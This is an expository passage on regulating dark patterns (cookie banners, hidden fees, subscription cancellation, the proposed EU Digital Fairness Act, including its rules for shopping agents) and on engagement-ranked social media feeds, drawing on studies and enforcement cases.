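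The law let each website design its own consent banner, and websites earned more when visitors accepted tracking. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of tracking sold for 52% less. At that discount, a site where half the visitors accept tracking earns 74% of what it would earn if everyone accepted (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.74). A new banner that raises acceptance to 72% would bring that to 85%, increasing advertising income by about 15%. Visitors are unlikely to leave over the change, because they can't see which companies are tracking them.

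In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues checked the consent banners of 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading ready-made consent tools. They tested for three minimum conditions: consent had to be explicit, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes could start ticked.

| What the banner did | Share of 680 sites |
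|---|---|
| Treated an action such as scrolling or staying on the page as consent | 32.5% |
| Had no button for refusing everything | 50.1% |
| Made refusing everything as easy as accepting | 12.6% |
| Ticked optional purposes or companies in advance | 56.2% |
| Met all three minimum conditions | 11.8% |

Nouwens and colleagues also tested different banners on 40 people as they browsed. Taking the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or companies on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the first result suggests why half the sites had no refusal button at all.

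In autumn 2020, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, turned the general principle into a simple test, saying that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them. It gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply. It sent formal notices to dozens of organizations in 2021, and that December it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Each company had three months to fix this or pay a further €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022, Google began to put "Reject all" next to "Accept all", first in France and then elsewhere in Europe.

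The CNIL's own figures suggest that tracking fell as well. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share of popular French sites that placed more than six cookies from outside companies dropped from 24% to 12%, and the share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%. There was no comparison group, and some browsers were already blocking these cookies, so the French rule probably doesn't account for the whole change.

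In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024), Nataliia Bielova and colleagues tested six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the refusal button had a substantial effect on what people chose. The designs also influenced the choices people made shortly afterwards on neutral banners. Someone who accepts cookies on a banner with equal buttons may therefore be following a habit learned from unfair ones.

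Some companies let users refuse tracking but charged them for it or did not fully honor the refusal. News sites began to offer a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription. Meta did the same on Facebook and Instagram in November 2023, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under a competition law for the largest platforms. The clothing retailer Shein had a "Reject all" button, but when the CNIL fined the company €150 million in September 2025, it said the site had continued to place and read cookies after visitors pressed the button.

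### Advertised prices

In StubHub's experiment, hiding fees until checkout raised sales considerably, but other sellers may gain much less. *To Buy or Not to Buy?* (2020), by Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt, Mats Köster and Matthias Sutter, reports a test on more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema's website. When the site hid the surcharge for 3D films until checkout, more people started a purchase, but more of them gave up when they saw the total. Sales were about the same either way. The cinema's customers may have found it easier to give up than StubHub's customers, who had many more seats and prices to compare.

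Both experiments concern a single seller. The best evidence on what happens when all sellers change together comes from American air fares. Since January 2012, the US Department of Transportation has required airlines and travel sites to include all mandatory taxes and fees in the fares they advertise. In *Hidden Baggage* (2020), Sebastien Bradley and Naomi Feldman compared routes with different amounts of tax. After the change, demand and ticket revenue fell on the more heavily taxed routes, and airlines absorbed more of the tax by lowering their pre-tax fares. The taxes had not changed, so travellers had apparently been overlooking part of the price.

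Under the rule, airlines could still leave optional charges out of the advertised fare. Their income from baggage fees in the United States rose from about $3.5 billion in 2012 to about $7 billion in 2023. Airlines may have responded to the rule by shifting charges from fares to bag fees, but they had started charging for bags several years before it, and the number of passengers also grew.

The way a short-term rental site displays prices can change which home looks cheapest. Suppose one flat costs $100 a night plus a $120 cleaning fee, and another costs $140 a night with no fee. The first looks cheaper on a list of nightly prices, but a two-night stay costs $320 there and $280 at the second. A host who moves part of the nightly price into the cleaning fee will rise in the list without becoming cheaper.

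Since July 2024, California's SB 478 has required most businesses to include all mandatory charges except taxes and shipping in their advertised prices. Restaurants won an exemption days before the law took effect and may add a service charge if they display it clearly.

Airbnb let guests switch to total prices in late 2022 and made them the default worldwide in April 2025. It has reported that hosts of about 300,000 listings reduced or dropped their cleaning fees after the option appeared. This suggests that hosts respond to what guests can see, but it doesn't show that guests paid less, since hosts could have raised their nightly prices instead.

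The FTC proposed a similar rule for almost the whole US economy in 2023. But the final version, in force since 12 May 2025, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including hotels and holiday rentals. Businesses in these markets must show the total price whenever they advertise a price, and more prominently than most other pricing information. They may leave taxes, shipping and charges for optional extras out of the total. The rule does not limit how much they charge.

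A hotel must therefore include a compulsory "resort fee" in its advertised price. But it can still shroud the avoidable extras in Gabaix and Laibson's model, such as parking, phone calls and room service, by leaving them out of that price.

### Cancelling a subscription

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records for ten popular services to estimate how much companies earn from subscribers who don't get round to cancelling. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the service often needs the new number before it can charge the customer again, so the customer has to decide whether to continue. Cancellations jumped in those months. From the size of the jump, Einav and colleagues estimated that inattention raised the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid. The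 estimates would be too high if some customers who wanted to stay never got round to entering the new number.

People partly expect their own inertia. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain describe working with a European newspaper that offered trial subscriptions to about two million readers. Some readers saw a trial that renewed automatically, while others saw one that ended by itself. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers took the trial when it renewed automatically. Automatic renewal therefore put off many possible customers at the start, and a rival that promised not to use it might have won some of them. Readers could take the renewal terms into account because the offer made them clear. A company that puts its terms in small print may lose fewer sign-ups and still keep the income from inertia.

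The US rules on such renewals are general. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) requires sellers to disclose their terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. It does not define "simple". In October 2024, the FTC adopted a more specific "click-to-cancel" rule, which required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and to let customers who joined online cancel online. The FTC had also proposed requiring yearly reminders and banning sellers from pitching offers to cancelling customers who had not agreed to hear them, but it dropped both proposals from the final rule.

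A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply with its main provisions. The court objected to the procedure and did not decide whether the requirements were lawful. When the FTC proposes a rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must publish an analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment. The FTC had predicted a smaller effect and skipped this step. An administrative law judge then found that the rule would cross the threshold unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, even at the lowest rates. The FTC published an analysis with its final rule, but the court held that this came too late for critics to respond.

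The FTC restarted the process in early 2026 by asking for comments. Meanwhile it relies on ROSCA, the law behind its case against Uber and its settlement with Amazon. Such a case helps subscribers to other services only if the companies that run those services take it as a warning.

Germany's rule leaves companies much less to interpret. Since July 2022, a business that sells continuing contracts online to consumers must have a button labelled "cancel contracts here", or something equally clear. The button must lead directly to a page where the customer enters a few details and presses "cancel now", and the business must confirm the cancellation at once. If there is no such button, customers may end the contract at any time without a notice period. In May 2025, Germany's highest civil court held that the rule applies even when the customer pays once in advance and the contract ends automatically.

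German consumer associations checked hundreds of websites in the months after the rule took effect and found many with a missing or unlawful button. They sent formal warnings and sued some of the companies, and courts ruled against sites that put the button behind a login. The checks measured how many companies had the button, which doesn't show how many people stopped paying for subscriptions they didn't want.

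### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's first general ban on dark patterns is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. It bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The smallest companies are exempt. The article lists three practices that future guidance might address: making one option more prominent, asking again after a user has already answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

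The ban does not apply to practices that fall under the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, so it excludes most cookie banners and most sales tricks. It also does not cover an ordinary online shop that sells only its own goods.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly because of the blue checkmark. The mark had once meant that the company had checked who was behind an account, but X had begun selling it without a meaningful check. The Commission treated this as deceptive design under Article 25 because it left users less able to judge which accounts were authentic.

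### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a much broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its explanatory memorandum says that the EU designed its existing rules on unfair practices for a market without influencers, in-app purchases or digital subscriptions. A 2024 review had found those rules still necessary but incomplete. The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive on unfair practices, which each of the 27 member states had to write into its own law, and put most of its content into a regulation that applies directly in all of them.

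The change of legal form matters for enforcement because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Under the proposal, it could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the Act and a companion law on enforcement could together save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text.

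Article 10 repeats much of the wording of Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the Act's blacklist would ban 62 commercial practices in all circumstances, ten of them dark patterns. The ten include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making it seem that the highlighted option is the only one.

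The Commission could add new dark patterns to the list without going back to the legislature. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair practices change offline too. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over the power, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature.

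The subscription rules go further than the American rule that the court struck down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that every online subscription would need a termination button. Customers would get reminders before renewals, and a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted.

The proposal also recognizes that anyone may be easy to exploit at times. The existing directive ties vulnerability to age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity. The new text adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement, which might cover a recent bereavement. Some members of the European Parliament consider even this too narrow. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes the Danish member Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be deceived online. The Commission's impact assessment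 favoured a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive data.

#### Addictive design

Services would have to let people turn off features that could lead to excessive or compulsive use. Ströbele Romero lists endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, misleading notifications, and "streaks", which count the consecutive days someone has used an app. The duty would apply whether a company designed a feature to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it, so it would also cover features adopted only because they won an A/B test.

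These features would stay on for adults unless they switched them off. Katarina Barley, a German member of the Parliament, wants them off by default. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, answered that many adults like the features, for example when a streak keeps them exercising or learning a language. She said the switch would have to be very visible. But Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens, predicts another "stupid cookie banner", with users having to accept or refuse addictive features at every site they visit.

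Virkkunen is right that some people want streaks, but they could turn them on just as easily as others could turn them off. The default applies to everyone who doesn't choose, and the identity-theft experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz suggests that this could be a large group. If streaks were off by default, though, companies would have a reason to pester people to turn them on.

#### Shopping agents

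Article 26 would apply to software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Dolejš notes that this definition does not depend on the EU's legal definition of AI, so it could include a simple program that reorders washing powder on a fixed schedule. When consumers first use such software, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or let it buy without asking. They could change this setting at any time.

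If the agent's provider receives money for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, regardless of the setting. Christoph Busch, a German law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the aim is to prevent "double agents". Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to stop at each purchase that earned it a commission. The inconvenience would give providers a reason to avoid commissions.

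This protection depends on people reading the disclosure. Someone who uses an agent to save time may approve the tenth request as quickly as they accept cookies. The rule also covers only conflicts of interest, so it would not help when a seller exploits a weakness in the agent without paying its provider. The article does not cover financial services, though a poor choice of loan or insurance can cost far more than a poor choice of washing powder.

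### Why some rules held

Outsiders can easily check whether companies follow some of these rules. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, used software to find unlawful cookie banners and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Within about a month, the companies had corrected 42% of the violations, though most companies had not fixed everything. This worked because anyone with a browser can see whether a refusal button is missing. It is much harder to see whether a shop really has only five items left, as Mathur and colleagues found, so a ban on false scarcity may achieve little unless regulators demand the stock records. The fault in Shein's refusal button also could not be found just by looking at the banner. Someone had to examine the cookies to learn that refusing did not work.

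Precise wording makes a rule easier to check, and a company can't defend itself by saying it misunderstood. Two lawyers can argue for years about whether a cancellation process is "simple", as the American law requires, but they will rarely disagree about whether a page has a button marked "cancel contracts here". But precise rules are also easier to get around. A company that is forbidden to hide the refusal button can still make it grey, and a ban on grey buttons would not stop a website from charging people who refuse. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act is meant to close such gaps by banning any conduct that undermines the Act's new digital rules, but that wording is vague, which makes the ban hard to enforce.

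The size of a penalty matters less than how it compares with the income from breaking the rule. Suppose a practice earns a company *G* a year for *n* years, and the company expects a fine *F* with probability *q*. Breaking the rule pays if

*nG* > *qF*

In September 2024, Canada's Competition Tribunal ordered the cinema chain Cineplex to pay C$38.9 million, the amount it had collected from an online booking fee that it left out of its advertised prices. If penalties only matched what companies had gained, and regulators caught half of the offenders, the average offender would keep half the money. The CNIL's daily penalties work better in this respect, because a company pays more the longer it delays.

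Companies find it hardest to substitute a new design when a rule takes away the income as well as the old design. The CARD Act's fee limits saved cardholders money whatever their statements looked like, whereas its disclosure rule achieved little. Requiring customers to actively accept charges after a free trial would work like the fee limits. A company could no longer profit from customers who forget about a trial, and would have to remind them of it and persuade them to pay. Some companies would probably design a misleading "continue" button, but they would need to trick each customer into pressing it, whereas today they can charge customers who do nothing.

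## Feeds ranked for engagement, 2012 to 2023

Most people on Facebook have more posts waiting than they could look through in one session, according to its owner, Meta. Social networks and video sites therefore have to choose what each person sees. In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. The largest platforms have since moved to recommender systems that predict what each user will do with each item.

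These platforms are mostly free and earn money from advertising, so they earn more when people use them more. A confusing checkout page affects a customer a few times a year, but a feed selects content for the same person many times a day.

### How a feed puts posts in order

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, divides ranking into four parts. The software starts with an inventory of posts from the user's friends, groups and chosen pages. It then gathers signals, which are any data that might help, and uses them to predict how likely the user is to comment on each post, share it and so on. Finally, it combines the predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

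The score is essentially a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a reply, and each *w* is a weight that the company chooses. In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author answered 75 times as much. Twitter soon changed the numbers. In 2026 the platform, now called X, still scored posts by a weighted combination of predicted actions.

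The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a feed ranks two posts by counting only likes and comments, with each like worth 1 point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| An argument about a local school | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

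The photo ranks above the argument if a comment is worth 5 points and below it if a comment is worth 30, with the order switching at 7.5. An engineer might raise the weight to encourage conversation and end up promoting quarrels, because the formula counts all comments equally, whether their writers are delighted or furious.

### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

In 2011, YouTube's recommender system was designed to get as many clicks as possible. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the engineer Cristos Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video whose thumbnail showed a good punch, but that only showed a man in his living room talking about the fight. The disappointed viewer would try another video, and then another, and YouTube would count each one as a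 view.

On 15 March 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but as many people visited as before, and they watched for longer. Some video makers lost much of their income. One told Goodrow that they had quit a job to make videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. Goodrow considered those videos misleading.

YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube a lot of room to grow. YouTube designed the new system to lengthen the whole visit, which also meant more advertisements, so the system credited a video for what people watched after it as well.

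Watch time was a better proxy than clicks because people soon stop watching a video with a misleading thumbnail, but it also counts time that viewers later regret. Goodrow, writing for YouTube years later, admitted he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

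YouTube disputes that such videos hold people's attention better. Goodrow reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style material, which suggests that the material had been reducing total viewing time. He adds that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than other videos. This is weaker evidence, because the average covers all viewers, and a personalized feed can direct such videos to the few people who will watch them for hours.

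Facebook became a serious rival in video soon afterwards. By 2015 it was counting a view whenever a video had been on screen for three seconds, and it did not disclose watch time. Goodrow was frustrated that the press compared the two companies by views, but YouTube kept ranking by watch time. YouTube could keep the better measure while its rival publicized a worse one, perhaps because watch time also brought in more advertising.

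### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less, and they continued to post less about their own lives. Facebook's data scientists never fully worked out why. People inside the company feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents.

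In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz on documents disclosed by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, lists the points Facebook assigned to interactions in early 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least about five words, was worth 30. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the two people were connected only by belonging to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant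 comment from a stranger could still earn 9 points.

Facebook chose these numbers in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of the comments.

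The change mostly worked by Facebook's measures. In tests in August 2018, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, though a later internal note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt their feeds had become worse.

#### What publishers and parties did

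That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble attracting an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

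Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works".

Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to say that an algorithm made it nasty. But in November 2018, a Facebook researcher found some support for Peretti's complaint. BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since an infuriating story could attract both.

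A year after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing especially well on Facebook. Nieman Lab, which reported the finding, cautioned that such articles might have risen without help from the ranking. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was less dramatic than it sounded, because Facebook already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts.

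Hagey and Horwitz also report that staff proposed fixes. In April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing one that would have removed a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to a memo by the manager who briefed him, he would not adopt it if it reduced MSI much. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Facebook's published reply, Clegg (2021) accuses the newspaper of quoting selectively and inventing motives. He argues that some proposals have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one does not mean the company ignores its research. That is reasonable in general, but it does not explain how Facebook weighed a loss of MSI against the harm its own staff described.

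Competition is easiest to see here among the publishers and parties. Facebook set the weights for everyone, and a publisher that stuck to calm stories risked losing its place in the feed to one that didn't. The documents contain much less evidence of pressure from other platforms. Facebook worried that people would leave, but one employee expected them to leave if the app was bad for them, which was a reason to improve it.

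### Competing for a fixed number of hours

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model competition between platforms directly. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, and a user then decides which platforms to join and how much time to give each of them. In one version, her enjoyment of a platform is

*v*(*a* − *d*)

where *a* is the time she gives it and *d* is its addictiveness, which can also be measured in hours. The function *v* rises with time, but each additional hour adds less than the one before. Raising *d* by one hour means that she needs an extra hour on the platform to enjoy it as much as she did before. This could happen because she has got used to it, as people do with a drug.

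Suppose she has four hours to divide between two platforms and nothing better to do with them. She does best when an extra minute is worth the same on both, which happens when *a*₁ − *d*₁ = *a*₂ − *d*₂. If neither is addictive, she gives each two hours. If the first platform raises *d* to 1, she solves

*a*₁ − 1 = *a*₂ and *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 4

and gives it 2.5 hours, leaving 1.5 for its rival. The first platform has become worse and gained half an hour. If its rival does the same, they are back to two hours each.

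The last column below uses *v*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*), one of the functions that Ichihashi and Kim suggest.

| Addictiveness of the two platforms | Hours on the first | Hours on the second | User's total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.26 |

The half-hour gain is business stealing, because all of it comes from the rival. Neither platform can safely stop on its own, because it would drop to 1.5 hours if it returned to zero while the other stayed at 1.

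#### When users can refuse to join

The user can also leave a platform, which limits how far each one raises *d*. When both platforms have a *d* of 1, she gets 1.26 from using both and 0.95 from spending all four hours on one, so she keeps both. At 1.5, she gets 0.79 from using both and 0.92 from using one, so she drops one. Each platform therefore raises *d* until she is just willing to keep it, at about 1.4 in this example.

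Now suppose there is only one platform. She would give it all four hours anyway, so its owner gains nothing by making it addictive, and she enjoys it at 0.98. With two competing platforms, she ends up with about 0.93, even though she has more choice. (The owner of a single platform has no reason to avoid addictive features either, but would avoid them if they cost anything to build.)

Competition can help when the user has time to spare. Ichihashi and Kim plot a case in which a user gives up 0.5 units of benefit from other activities for every hour she spends online. With a single platform that wasn't addictive, she would choose to spend about 42 minutes on it. The results depend on how much time she has.

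| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's benefit after the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| Half an hour | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| One hour | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| One hour | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If a user has only half an hour, a single platform already gets all of it, and adding a rival makes things worse. If she has an hour, a single platform uses addictive features to take up the remaining 18 minutes, until she is barely willing to join. A rival gives her an alternative, so both platforms have to be less addictive than the single one was.

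Some other conditions change the result. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition always makes platforms more addictive than they would be if they maximized joint profits, and the platforms would earn more if they all agreed to a limit. If people could use only one platform, they would choose one without addictive features, so platforms would have to omit them. A platform that charges a fixed fee and earns nothing from attention also has no reason to add them. If a feature makes people both happier and more willing to spend time on the platform, competition improves the service.

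The user in this model understands how addictive each platform is before she joins, but once she has joined, a more short-sighted version of herself decides how long to stay. A user who didn't foresee this would join platforms she should avoid, so the risk of her refusing to join would restrain platforms less. Ichihashi and Kim cite work by Hunt Allcott and colleagues as evidence that digital services can be habit-forming, but they don't estimate how addictive real platforms are or how scarce people's attention is.

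### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

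This design deals with a problem in earlier research. People who see a lot of angry posts may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Similarly, many viewers of extreme YouTube channels arrived through subscriptions or links from other websites rather than through YouTube's recommendations.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

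| Ranked tweets compared with the newest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (by 0.17 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased use, even though it selected political tweets that people said they wanted less.

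Users slightly preferred the ranked feed for tweets in general, so it did not work against them in every way. Its readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, on the theory that people return to a site that cheers them up.

Ranking a feed by what users say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets to put the ones the user said they wanted at the top. The new list contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards the user's political opponents as the engagement-ranked feed. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects on their feelings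 lasted.

### Hiding hostile posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured what a company might lose by making its feed more civil. The 742 participants, who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube on a computer, installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid posts and comments that at least three in ten people would probably call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what this group would have seen.

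Overall engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 SD. The effect was largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the two companies lost about $440, a tiny sum, but the loss would be much larger across Facebook's roughly three billion users. Facebook could make up the loss if advertisers paid more to appear on a more civil site, though there is little evidence that they would.

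People in this group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on related websites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the extra time went to other social media, such as Reddit. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that rivals discourage a platform from cleaning up its feed, because the extension did what a platform would do if it acted alone. The experiment doesn't show how much people would have cut back if every site had hidden such posts. None of the experiments changed the number of competing platforms, so they can't show whether more competition makes feeds more hostile.

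Users who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. A platform that hides toxic posts therefore benefits other people in ways it isn't paid for.

More engagement did not reliably mean that people were worse off. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing by doing so. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked people how much money they would want for reading similar posts later. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but not for a post that merely contained swearing, which they found more entertaining than a similar post without it.

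A later experiment makes the harm harder to identify. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week experiment with 664 users that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for one group. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in that group worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

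The people with filtered feeds were lonelier. The effect was stronger for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from large accounts, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, which groups posts by topic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that even a hostile post can tell people what their friends and political allies are arguing about. If they are right, some of the engagement with toxic posts reflects something users value. The result doesn't include the harm such posts do to the people they attack.

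### Leaving alone and leaving together

Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of leaving Facebook. In their first experiment, people deactivated their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. In another, before the 2020 election, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by about 0.06 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would be about 1.4 and 0.9 points. According to these experiments, Facebook made people slightly worse off on average, but participants gave up all of Facebook, so the results can't show how much of the harm came from ranking.

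Those studies also measured what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked what people would want if others left too. In 2023 experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, they offered students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a method that gave them an incentive to state their true price. They also asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate, including themselves. The researchers said they would carry this out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

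| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving if the other participants had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows fit together when each situation is compared with a world without TikTok. The average user is $24 worse off with TikTok than she would be if it didn't exist. But she would have to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, so being the only one off TikTok would leave her $79 worse off than if it didn't exist. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they kept using the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

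The students may not be typical. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up a platform may like it less than others do. On average, participants in the Instagram study thought the mass deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably didn't cause the result. A general dislike of phones probably didn't cause it either, since students placed a clearly positive value on map apps when asked the same questions about them.

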